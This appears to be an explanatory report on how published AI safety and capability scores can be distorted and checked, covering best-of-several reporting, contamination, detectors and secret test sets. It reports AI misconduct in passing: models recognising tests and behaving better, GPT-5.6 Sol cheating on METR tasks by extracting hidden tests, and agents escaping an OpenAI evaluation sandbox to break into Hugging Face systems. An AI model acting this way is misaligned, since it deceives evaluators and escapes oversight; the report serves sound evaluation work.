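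Young tested five of the classifiers with seven different templates, the standard text that surrounds a prompt and asks for a verdict. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. It scored 63.2% with the template designed for it, so a developer could have gained six points by using another company's template and reporting only that result. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point. Chatbots are also sensitive to their instructions, as xAI's figures for Grok 4 showed.

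In a test of dangerous capability, the settings that favour the developer are those that make the model look weak. If a model completes a hazardous task on 5% of attempts, a developer that allows one attempt per task can accurately report a 5% success rate. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success.

A developer can also leave out the worst part of a result. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 refusal prompts concern hacking, and these produce 9 of a model's 12 harmful answers. The model fails the whole test, with harmful answers to 1.2% of prompts. For the other 900 prompts, the rate is only 0.3%, and a press release could report that figure alone as "everyday safety". Wohnig and colleagues list this kind of selective reporting among the practices that current norms often allow.

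They also describe how a test's creators can bias the comparison before anyone runs the test. If the creators keep only the questions that certain models fail, those models start at a disadvantage and any new model looks better than it is. A refusal test has this fault if its prompts were chosen because one company's model failed to refuse them.

A developer may deliberately try several settings and report the best one. It can also choose a biased setting by accident, because it naturally tests its model with the template and tools it already uses, and those suit its own model best.

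### Testing many versions and reporting the best

A developer can also run a test several times and publish only the best result, even if each run was sound. In the running example, suppose a model would give harmful answers to 1.2% of all harmful requests. It should fail, because it would average 12 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts and the limit is ten. But the number varies from one set of prompts to another, so the model will pass on some sets.

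If every prompt has the same 1.2% chance of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others, the binomial distribution gives the chance of a pass:

P(10 or fewer) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.012^k × 0.988^(1000 − k), for k from 0 to 10, ≈ 0.35

C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 1,000 prompts go wrong. The model passes about 35% of the time. In five independent attempts, the probability that all fail is (1 − 0.35)^5, or about 0.12, so at least one passes about 88% of the time.

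| True rate of harmful answers | Passes in one attempt | Passes at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.2% | 35% | 88% |
| 1.5% | 12% | 46% |
| 2.0% | 1% | 5% |

Repeated attempts greatly increase the chance of passing for a model just over the limit, but only slightly for a much worse model. An honest developer might also want a second attempt, because a model that is safe enough by the test's own standard still fails almost one time in five (first row).

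The 88% assumes that the five attempts are independent, which would be roughly true if each used 1,000 fresh prompts. But a model run again on the same prompts tends to fail on the same ones. Suppose that nine prompts always get a harmful answer, 30 get one a tenth of the time, and the rest never do. The average is still 12 harmful answers per run, but a run now passes only if at most one of the 30 gets a harmful answer. The chance of that is 18%, and the chance that at least one of five runs passes is 64%. If 11 prompts always got a harmful answer, the model would fail every run.

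Different versions of a model vary more than repeated runs of one version do, though versions built from the same base model probably share many failures. Some versions may also be safer than others, which is a good reason to test several and pick the safest. But the published score of the chosen version will tend to overstate its safety, because the version that scores best was usually lucky as well as safe. Singh and colleagues state the general rule that when scores contain random error, the highest of two or more is on average higher than any single one would be.

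A team can benefit from failed attempts without deciding to hide them. If it tests until something passes and then moves on to the next job, it has the same 88% chance of passing within five attempts.

Chatbot Arena provides the best evidence that companies do this. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 live comparisons in early 2025 to identify unreleased models on the site. They found 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

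The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model of their own to see how much luck affected the scores. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The team's simulations also show that submitting more versions produces a higher best score, but the size of the effect is much less certain, because the paper puts it at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

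Most of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and their complaint began with the treatment of their own model. The experiment with identical copies is still persuasive, because two copies of one model can't differ in quality. But the Arena measures popularity rather than safety. Publishing only the best of several scores would inflate a safety result too, but the Arena case doesn't show that developers have done this.

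The paper recommends limiting each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time and publishing every score. Publishing every score matters more, because if a provider made three independent attempts and reported only the best, the 1.2% model would still pass 72% of the time.

### Five kinds of contamination

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five kinds, according to which remedy fails against each. Their central claim is that keeping a test set private stops only one of the five. The table lists the categories with invented examples from safety testing.

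| Kind | What reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, in any wording | A translated copy of the refusal prompts is in the training data | Withhold the items and remove copies |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | An evaluator writes a secret biology question from a published article that the model has read | Track where items come from, or require several sources to be combined |
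| Temporal | The outcome that settles the answer | A test asks the model to find a software flaw that became public before its training ended | Use questions still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that items follow | New refusal prompts have the same form as hundreds of published ones | Vary the items without changing what they measure, and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A model with web access finds the answer key | Cut off access, clean the test environment and read the transcripts |

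Training on reworded test items counts as direct contamination in this scheme, because withholding the test would have prevented it. If a model refuses harmful requests only when they are phrased in a familiar style, that is distributional contamination, which is harder to spot because the model has never seen the actual items. The scheme doesn't cover choosing favourable test settings or reporting results selectively, since neither leaks information about the answers.

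Unlike the other kinds, acquired contamination is specific to a particular run, so a benchmark's builders can't rule it out for later users. Whoever ran the test has to say whether the model had web access and whether anyone read the transcripts.

The team then examined whether published documents contain this information. Two coders who had not helped design the scheme read 41 documents: 12 system cards from developers, 20 benchmark papers and nine reports by outside evaluators. For the first capability score in each document, they coded eight topics as reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable. The topics were the five kinds of contamination, the elicitation method, scores for subgroups of items, and whether others could generate fresh items.

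Of the 38 documents left after three dropped out, 13% fully reported how the evaluator had elicited the model's performance. Only 5% fully addressed direct contamination, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination. System cards did worse on elicitation than benchmark papers, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The coders looked only at capability scores, so these figures don't show how developers report refusal tests.

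The coders often disagreed with each other. The study measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. On the 29 documents the coders had not used for practice, kappa for the eight topics ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder went back over some documents, the kappa between their earlier and later answers was 0.84.

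The two lowest kappa values, for derivative and distributional contamination, are less alarming than they look, because kappa can be low even when coders usually agree if nearly all documents get the same code. Here the coders gave the same code for 79% of documents, nearly always "absent". The disagreement over acquired contamination is a real problem. The coders agreed on 55% of documents, and ten of the 18 disagreements left after a clarification were about whether the topic applied to the test at all.

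One author settled the disputed codes, so a figure such as 13% is a rough indication. The finding that documents mostly leave out contamination is more reliable, because the coders tended to agree about when it was left out. For now, a regulator couldn't expect two inspectors using this manual to reach the same verdict on acquired contamination. Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators fill in a form themselves and be allowed to answer "unknown". That should be easier than having outsiders infer the facts, but they haven't yet tested it.

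### What the model does during the test

A model can also distort its own score, even when the developer has kept the test items out of the training data and reported every run.

Evaluation awareness can inflate a safety score even when no answers have leaked. If a model recognises a refusal test and is more careful, its score will be better than its behaviour with real users. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests in ordinary use, but recognises 60% of the test prompts as a test and refuses all of those. It then gives harmful answers to 2% of the remaining 40%, so its measured rate is 0.8% and it passes. In a test of dangerous capability, a model that recognised the test and held back would also look safer than it is.

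Publishing test items makes a test easier for a model to recognise, because the model may have read the prompts along with a description of their purpose. This can happen without any developer intending it. A model can also recognise a test from secret items if they look artificial, for example because they lack the background a real user would give. OpenAI reported signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2, but these don't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't recognised a test. Estimating that requires a separate comparison.

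A model that remembers the prompts and approved responses from a published refusal test looks safer than it is, but one that recites the published answer key of a chemistry test looks more dangerous than it is. The second model may be unable to answer a new question of the same difficulty. Recall inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified in the same way.

Models with tools can also search for answers during a test. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the agents reached an answer key. They treat the incident as evidence that isolation can fail, but not of how often it does.

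A model can also get a better score by interfering with the scorer. Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from contamination because it changes how the scorer treats an answer, not what the model knows. The distinction helps when choosing a remedy, since better isolation won't fix a faulty scoring program. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, uses "cheating" for both, defining it to cover exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended.

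METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case the model obtained information about the hidden tests that would score its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR does this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. To calculate the time horizon, METR has to decide how to treat the runs in which the model cheated.

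Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 35 honest failures and 25 cases of cheating. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 53% if the tester excludes those attempts, and 65% if the tester counts them as successes. The table shows these invented rates beside METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

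| Treatment of cheating | Invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40 of 100, or 40% | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 40 of 75, or 53% | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counts as success | 65 of 100, or 65% | Over 270 hours |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, even though the model's answers are the same in all three rows. The horizon varies much more than a success rate would because it can fall beyond the longest tasks in the test, where METR has no data to constrain it. Excluding the cheating also removed the results for several of the long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval around the 71-hour estimate.

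METR usually counts cheating as failure. If it had done so here and published only that result, readers would have seen 11.3 hours, which Transformer describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. That figure could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the same runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of what the model can do.

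METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text METR published.

METR believes that the prompts in its own testing software can affect how often a model cheats. Two careful testers might therefore find different amounts of cheating in the same model, and disagree about its capability even if they followed the same scoring rule. The difficulty has persisted beyond this one model. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities that matter for automating AI research as "getting harder to measure".

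## Checking whether a published score can be trusted

People outside the company usually can't inspect a model's training data, but they can still check a published score. Reading how the developer got the score is free. Running the model on prompts it hasn't seen is the most informative check, but it only works if someone has kept such prompts back. If nobody has, rewording prompts, comparing dates and searching for planted markers can help.

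### What to look for in the disclosure

A score applies to one version of a model, tested in one way on one set of items, so the reader should look for these details first.

| Detail | What to find | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, with safeguards on or off | The developer may have changed the model since |
| Settings | Instructions around each prompt, tools, web access, grader | Nobody can repeat the test or compare it with another |
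| Attempts | Tries per prompt, and any earlier runs or versions | The score may be the best of several |
| Elicitation | Who tried to get round the safeguards, how and for how long | The test may have been too gentle |
| Dates | When the items became public and when the training data ended | The model may have read the items |
| Subgroups | Results for each type of item | A good average may hide one bad category |

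In the running example, the developer sent each prompt once, as written. The 0.5% therefore applies to people who make a harmful request plainly and give up after one refusal. Suppose the prompts became public in January and the model's training data ended in June. The training data could include the prompts, so further checks are worthwhile, but the dates don't show that it does.

The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose has fields for subgroup results, elicitation effort, contamination controls, and whether others can generate fresh test items. An answer of "unknown" is more useful than a blank, because it shows that the developer hasn't established the answer. For tests in which the model uses tools, readers should also look for monitoring that the model couldn't access. Angulo and colleagues report that even the transcripts from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face contained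 alterations.

### Comparing public prompts with hidden ones

Suppose an evaluator has kept back 500 prompts of the same kind as the 1,000 public ones. The model gives harmful answers to 5 of the public prompts and 20 of the hidden ones.

Gap = 20/500 − 5/1,000 = 4.0% − 0.5% = 3.5 percentage points

Standard error = √(0.005 × 0.995/1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96/500) ≈ 0.90 points

95% interval = 3.5 ± 1.96 × 0.90 ≈ 1.7 to 5.3 points

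The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance. Because the interval excludes zero, chance is a poor explanation for this gap. If the model were equally likely to fail on any prompt, only about 8 of its 25 failures would be on hidden ones. The formula is rough when one set of prompts has just five failures, but Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives a similar interval of 2.0 to 5.6.

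The hidden result matters more than the gap for deciding whether the model is safe enough. If the hidden prompts are a fair sample of harmful requests, the best estimate of the failure rate is 4%, with an interval of about 2.6% to 6.1%, all of it well above the 1% limit.

The calculation assumes that each prompt is independent evidence. If both sets instead contain five wordings of each request, and all five always succeed or fail together, the hidden set has only 100 independent requests and the public set 200. The gap is still 3.5 points, but the interval widens to between −0.5 and 7.5, so chance could explain it.

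The tester should also run both sets on the same model version with the same settings, mix the prompts, and not tell the grader which set an answer came from. Otherwise an update to the model or a stricter grader could cause the gap.

### Ruling out harder hidden prompts

The model would also fail more often on the hidden prompts if they were harder to refuse, for example because they disguised the harmful purpose better. The interval allows only for chance, so it can't rule out a difference in difficulty.

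The best way for the evaluator to prevent the problem is to write all 1,500 prompts together and withhold 500 at random before publishing anything. Any remaining difference in difficulty between the two sets is then due to chance, which the interval already covers. If someone later edits or replaces prompts in only one set, the difference may no longer be due to chance alone.

Evaluators who write the hidden set afterwards have to show that it matches. The usual model for this is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used to check scores on GSM8k, a popular public set. They had people write new problems with about the same number of steps as the old ones, then tested the match in three ways:

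- People looking for the one new problem among four old ones found it 21.8% of the time, when guessing would succeed 20% of the time.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two models released before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both sets.

The second check doesn't work for a refusal test, because people don't "solve" a harmful prompt. Instead, experts could rate how harmful each request is and how well it hides its purpose, without knowing which set the request came from. The check with older models works unchanged. The table shows two possible results for an older model trained before the public prompts appeared.

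| Model | Public prompts | Hidden prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 3.5 points |
| Older model, first case | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | None |
| Older model, second case | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 22 of 500 (4.4%) | 3.8 points |

In the first case, the older model scores about the same on both sets. Subtracting its gap from the new model's leaves 3.5 points, with an interval of about 1.5 to 5.5, so familiarity with the public prompts is the more likely explanation. In the second case, the older model can't have seen either set, but its gap is about the same as the new model's. The hidden prompts are probably harder, and the comparison gives no reason to suspect the new model.

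Subtraction works best when the two models have similar failure rates. If an older model fails on 20% of public prompts and 24% of hidden ones, its gap is four points, but its failure rate is only a fifth higher on the hidden prompts, while the new model's is eight times as high. In that case, it would be wrong to attribute the new model's gap to difficulty. Testing several older models makes the result depend less on which one is chosen.

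Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on the public set, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Since then, some benchmark builders have prepared a matching hidden set from the start, as with the two halves of MCP-Atlas. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage, holds back 36 profiles that match its 48 public ones category by category. Other builders automatically generate new items at regular intervals.

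### When the gap is small or zero

A small gap may go unnoticed in samples of this size. For example, one developer trained its model to refuse the 12 prompts it had failed on, which cut the public rate to 0.2% but left the rate on other requests at 1.2%. That model would be expected to fail on 2 of 1,000 public prompts and 6 of 500 hidden ones. The one-point gap has an approximate interval from zero to two points, so it may not be distinguishable from zero even though the model exceeds the limit.

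A zero gap between public and hidden prompts doesn't show that the score can be trusted either, because a model that recognises tests in general and behaves better during them may do equally well on both sets. The test-aware model in the earlier example, with a 2% rate in ordinary use, would score about 0.8% on both if it recognised hidden prompts as often as public ones. To detect this, an evaluator would have to compare the model's test results with its behaviour in real use, or on prompts that it can't distinguish from real use.

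The public and hidden prompts may also share a style that the model has learned to refuse. And a capable model may have seen the public items but been able to solve them anyway. Zhang and colleagues thought this was the more likely reason that the best models did so well on GSM1k, since one company's largest model had no gap between its public and hidden scores even though several of its smaller models were overfitted. Such a model is contaminated, but its score is still a fair guide to how it will do on new problems.

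### Rewording the public prompts

A reader with access to the model can check a published score without a hidden test set by rewording the public prompts. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding on the types of change before scoring anything. For an arithmetic test, these might be different names, different numbers or an added clause that doesn't affect the answer. The tester then reports the scores on the original and changed items, with intervals.

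For the refusal test, suppose the model gives harmful answers to 5 original prompts and 25 reworded ones, and that 3 prompts fail in both versions. Rewording then turns 22 refusals into harmful answers and 2 harmful answers into refusals. The failure rate rises by (22 − 2)/1,000, or 2.0 points, with an interval of about 1.0 to 3.0.

Rewording a harmful request can easily turn it into a jailbreak. If the new wording obscures what the user wants, a higher failure rate doesn't show that the model had memorised the original. Before seeing any answers, graders should therefore confirm that the request is the same and just as plain in the new wording. An older model can again serve as a control.

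Even without contamination, a model may do worse on reworded requests because it is sensitive to phrasing. The cause matters less for a refusal test than for a mathematics exam, because users will phrase their requests in many ways. A model that gives harmful answers to 2.5% of plainly reworded requests is over the limit, whatever the cause.

This check misses a developer that has already trained on reworded prompts. It also tests only variations of the existing items, so it can't reveal kinds of harmful request that the test's writers never thought of.

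### Comparing items from before and after the training cut-off

If the items have dates, the tester can compare the model's scores on items from before its training data ended with its scores on later ones. In a hacking test, for example, the items might be software flaws made public before and after the cut-off. A model that does much better on the older flaws may be remembering the published solutions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with safety evaluation, lists the time between a benchmark's release and the training cut-off among the details an audit should record.

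The later items may be harder, so the tester needs the same evidence of equal difficulty as in the hidden-set comparison. The dates can also be misleading, because a developer may train its model further on newer data after the stated cut-off, and a prompt in a new test may be a copy of one that has been online for years. The date check offers no protection if a model with web access finds the answers online, even if the test was released after its training ended.

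*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, an evaluation system that generates a new test every six months from papers recently posted to arXiv, a research website. The researchers keep each test private until they have used it once, then publish it, marked as expired, so that others can repeat the work.

The first edition drew on papers from April to September 2024 in eight fields. Software turns passages into three types of question: putting shuffled sentences in order, choosing the sentences that fill gaps, and picking the sentence that comes next. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25% right. The team generated the computer-science test 32 times from the same papers, and one Llama model's scores had a standard deviation of less than a point. Model rankings on the three question types correlated with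 those on Chatbot Arena at 0.61 to 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

To estimate how much public tests flatter a model, the team calculates a "rugged score". For one pair of tests it is:

2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

A model that scores 60% on the public test and 20% on the private one gets a rugged score of 2 × 40/80, or 1. Across 14 models, rugged scores ranged from 0.48 to 1.41, and the Qwen and Phi families had the highest.

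The public tests are mostly MMLU and a harder version of it, which cover academic subjects, while the private tests require models to reassemble text. This difference in task could produce a large gap between public and private scores even in a model that had never seen MMLU, so these figures don't measure the amount of cheating.

Formatting probably accounts for some of it too. The testers limited answers to 50 tokens (short pieces of text) and required an exact match. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got only 3–6% of the next-sentence questions right, far below the rate expected from guessing, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 34–39%. The larger model probably didn't answer in the required form. If formatting errors cut a private score from 20% to 5%, the rugged score in the example above would rise from 1 to about 1.7 with no change in the model's training.

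Later editions, with about 1,100 questions each, report separately how often a model gave any answer. For a better comparison, a tester could run a new model on both an expired, published edition and the current private one, which have the same question types. Liang and colleagues plan to add expired editions to their public tests.

### Searching for marker strings

A benchmark's creators can include a "canary" in its files, which is a string of characters that would almost never occur by chance. If a model later reproduces the canary, the model was probably trained on text from the benchmark. Developers can also use the canary to filter the benchmark's files out of their training data.

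AgentFairBench's 28-character marker appears in the public files and is attached to every item in the hidden set. The detector searches a model's outputs for an exact copy, then for near copies with up to about four changed characters. Morla and colleagues tried it on 528 model outputs whose prompts had never contained the marker, and it flagged none, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.6%. They didn't test a contaminated model, so the trial doesn't show how often the detector misses one.

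Morla and colleagues describe their marker as "a tripwire, not a contamination test". Even a correct flag doesn't show that the model was trained on the answers, since it may have memorised only the marker, or somebody may have pasted the files into its prompt. Because AgentFairBench uses the same marker for both sets, a flag also doesn't show which set leaked, unless the developer never had access to the public files. Separate markers would be better. The absence of a flag is weak evidence against contamination, since anyone who copies or paraphrases the prompts can leave the marker out.

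A more robust marker is part of the questions themselves. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes rewriting each question so that its wording carries a faint statistical pattern, which later shows up in a model trained on it. In experiments with deliberately contaminated models of one billion parameters, detection grew stronger the more often the questions had appeared in training. Llama 3 models scored about as well on the rewritten questions as on the originals. But a test's creators must rewrite the questions before releasing them, so the method can't help with the thousands of prompts already online.

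### How often contamination detectors are wrong

Other detectors need no marker and look for signs of training in the model's predictions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) is the broadest recent test of these detectors, covering three methods and 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct, with inconclusive results counted as wrong.

LLM Dataset Inference checks whether a model predicts the test's text better than similar text that wasn't in its training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does much the same, but with comparison text written by another model. CoDeC measures whether showing the model other items from the test helps it predict the next one. If it doesn't, the model may already have been trained on the material.

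The table gives the results for two families of open models whose training data is public, so the researchers knew the right answers.

| Method | Pythia models | OLMo 2 models |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 correct | 12 of 18 correct |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 18 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 |

The first method did well on Pythia because the comparison text was truly similar. On OLMo 2, it wrongly indicated that all three sizes of the model had been trained on parts of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues think it was detecting differences in difficulty or style between the parts of each benchmark. Harder hidden prompts cause the same confusion, which here would lead to a false accusation of training on the benchmarks.

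CoDeC was right half the time on Pythia only because it flagged every dataset, seen or unseen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had the opposite fault on OLMo 2, where 12 of its 13 correct answers were for data that the models hadn't seen. It needs far more text than a typical benchmark contains. Its result on Pythia rose from 12 to 23 correct out of 32 when it had much larger collections to learn from.

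The benchmarks in this study covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, so its error rates may not hold for refusal prompts. Newer models may be even harder to check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors and found that most did little better than guessing in some settings. These methods also generally need the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which outsiders often can't get from a commercial model.

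A developer might nevertheless report that it ran a detector and found "no evidence of contamination". Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show why this may mean very little. For a detector that averages a score over all the items, they give an approximate formula for the smallest contaminated share that it has an 80% chance of finding:

smallest share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

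Here m is the number of items, and e is the difference between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. The 2.486 allows for a 5% rate of false alarms. With 1,000 prompts and an e of 0.5, the smallest detectable share is about 16%. If the developer had trained on 100 of the prompts, or 10%, the detector would probably have missed it.

The formula also assumes that the tester knows exactly how unseen items score. It was unreliable for small samples in all nine cases that passed the researchers' validity checks, so they recommend simulating the planned test instead. They also found exact copies easier to detect than paraphrases. A developer that reports a clean result should therefore say what share of the prompts its detector could have found, and whether that applies to paraphrases as well as exact copies.

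## Keeping the test questions secret while publishing the method

To keep scores trustworthy, Truong and colleagues want evaluators to keep a test's content private, replace it regularly and control who can see it. Evaluators would still publish the whole design, including the studies that show whether scores mean what the evaluator claims. Outsiders could then judge whether the refusal test is a sensible way to measure refusals, but developers couldn't train on its prompts.

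Truong and colleagues would also hide the rule for combining question scores, because developers can tune a model to the rule as well as to the questions. They can do this with Chatbot Arena, for example, because its ranking formula is public and fixed, even though its prompts change constantly. But a limit that a regulator will enforce has to be public, so an evaluator that sets a pass mark should publish it and the scoring rule, and keep only the questions and answer key secret.

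### Why hidden questions change what developers do

The theory comes from economic models in which one party sets a rule and another responds. The evaluator first announces a test, and the developer then decides how to spend its effort. The evaluator can anticipate that decision when designing the test.

In the running example, a developer whose model fails on 1.2% of harmful requests can pass by training the model on the prompts it failed, which might take days, or by improving its refusals in general, which might take months. The quick method is enough when the prompts are public. Keeping them secret makes general improvement the better use of the developer's time, because the developer doesn't know which failures to fix.

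A partial leak has a partial effect. Suppose the developer has seen a share q of the prompts in the next test and fixes every failure among them, without improving anything else:

Expected failure rate in the test = true failure rate × (1 − q)

A model with a true rate of 1.2% falls to the 1% limit on the test once the developer has seen a sixth of the prompts, but a model with a true rate of 4% does so only once the developer has seen three-quarters. Secrecy therefore protects much better against a model far over the limit than against one just over it.

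Two of the economic models that Truong and colleagues review also support keeping some details secret. Braverman and Garg (2020) show that a scoring system needs some randomness to best balance accurate verdicts against the effort people spend on influencing them. A hidden test set that keeps changing supplies that randomness. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study hidden weights. For example, an evaluator might announce that a safety grade will put most weight on either cyber or biological risks, without saying which, so a cautious developer has to work on both. Hiding the weights can work better than any fully open scheme if the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the evaluator which of the two it finds easier to work on.

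### When secrecy makes things worse

Truong and colleagues apply these models to AI developers by analogy and warn that the results depend on the assumptions. The most important assumption is that preparing for the test doesn't improve the AI model. Suppose instead that training on the 1,000 public prompts cut the failure rate on all other harmful requests from 1.2% to 0.7%. Keeping the prompts secret would then produce an accurate score but leave the AI model less safe.

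An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing a large practice set and scoring models on a separate hidden set. If training on the practice set also improves a model's score on the hidden set, the training was useful. This works for testing whether models refuse harmful requests, but not for testing dangerous skills, because nobody wants developers to train models in those skills.

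Secrecy can also backfire when developers guess wrongly about the test. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that hiding a scoring rule can make its results less accurate if the evaluator doesn't know what the people it judges believe about the rule. For instance, a developer might assume that the refusal test penalises any mention of explosives, and make its model refuse questions about quarrying. Publishing the test's design and some sample prompts would prevent most such mistakes.

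Scores on a fixed hidden test set also reveal information about what it contains, and developers could pool their results to work out more. Some would learn more than others, because a company that submits ten versions of a model can compare ten scores, while a start-up that submits one has no second score to compare it with.

### How the SAT and NIST do it

The SAT, a university admissions test in the United States, has long combined secret questions with a public design. Its owner, the College Board, keeps live questions confidential, supervises the exams and forbids candidates to disclose what they saw. It also publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades for different demographic groups.

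NIST does something similar for face recognition. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same images, which it often keeps secret even after the test. It publishes its protocols and detailed reports on each company's errors, including differences between demographic groups. Truong and colleagues call this the gold standard in its field, but they rate its design as only moderately open because outsiders see little of the specific tasks.

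AI evaluators face two difficulties that these tests largely avoid. An AI company can record every prompt that an evaluator sends to its servers, whereas a student remembers a few questions at most. The leading AI developers also mostly keep their models on their own servers, so an evaluator can't run them in-house as NIST does with face recognition software.

SAT scores can also be checked against an outcome they are meant to predict, such as college grades. The closest equivalent for a refusal test would be how often the model answers harmful requests from real users, which usually only the developer can count. An evaluator that publishes its design but has no such evidence has shown readers how the test works, but hasn't shown that its results predict how the model responds to real users.

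### Running a test with secret questions

An evaluator could run the refusal test in these steps.

1. **Write the items** to a public specification. In their proposal for a sealed exam, Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, ask the writer of each task for a scoring plan, the source of the material, the reason for thinking it is new, and the failure it should reveal.
2. **Validate them.** People who didn't write an item should check it, search for close copies online and try to trick the grader. Morla and colleagues had one practitioner in each field review the AgentFairBench profiles, and the reviewers agreed with 40 of 48 difficulty labels.
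3. **Publish the design**, with the scoring method, the pass mark and some samples. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a good model for this step. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full instructions to the model, its tools and time limits, and links to the code and to 12 sample problems out of 338.
4. **Commit to the hidden set** by publishing a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
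5. **Limit attempts** to one per model version, record every result, and report a total without saying which items the model failed.
6. **Retire items** once a developer's servers have received them.
7. **Appoint a keeper** that neither builds nor sells models, and separate the people who choose the items from those who run the test and those who write the report.

Morla and colleagues publish a hash for every hidden item, together with the set's size, composition and construction rules. Outsiders can see that the test's keeper committed to a set before scoring anyone, and a reviewer with access can check that the items still match the hashes. The hashes don't show that the items are any good. Hashing items one by one could also let a developer recognise test items by hashing every prompt it receives and comparing the results with the published list. Cruz and Aji avoid this by publishing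 a single hash of an encrypted archive.

Replacing retired prompts takes the most work. If the keeper has 2,400 prompts and retires the 400 exposed in each test, the pool lasts six tests. Four developers testing two models a year each would use it up in nine months. The keeper would then need 3,200 new prompts a year. If each one takes three expert hours to write and check, that is 9,600 hours a year, or more than five full-time jobs.

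The keeper could save money by drawing 400 prompts at random from the whole pool every time and retiring none. For a model with a true failure rate of 1.2%, the table shows what happens if the developer records the prompts and fixes every failure it finds.

| Earlier tests the developer recorded | Share of the next test it has seen | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 17% | 1.0% |
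| 2 | 31% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 42% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.5% |

A single earlier test is enough to bring this model down to the limit. Smaller tests would make the pool last longer, but they are less reliable. With 400 prompts and a limit of four harmful answers, the 1.2% model would pass by luck 48% of the time, compared with 35% with 1,000 prompts.

### The sealed exam

Cruz and Aji propose keeping the exam secret only until it is over, as the International Mathematical Olympiad does. The organisers publish a syllabus covering the input and output formats, the limits on time and tools, and the scoring, but keep even the types of task secret. Every developer commits to a fixed version of its model before the exam. One team then runs all the entries with the same software. After publishing the scores, the organisers release the tasks and the code. If anyone finds a scoring fault, the organisers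 disclose it, fix it and run every entry again.

A developer could still build 27 versions of a model, as Meta did before Llama 4, but it would have to choose one without knowing which does best on the real questions. The exam also uses up questions more slowly. If all the developers answer the same 400 questions at once, a pool of 2,400 lasts six sessions, however many take part.

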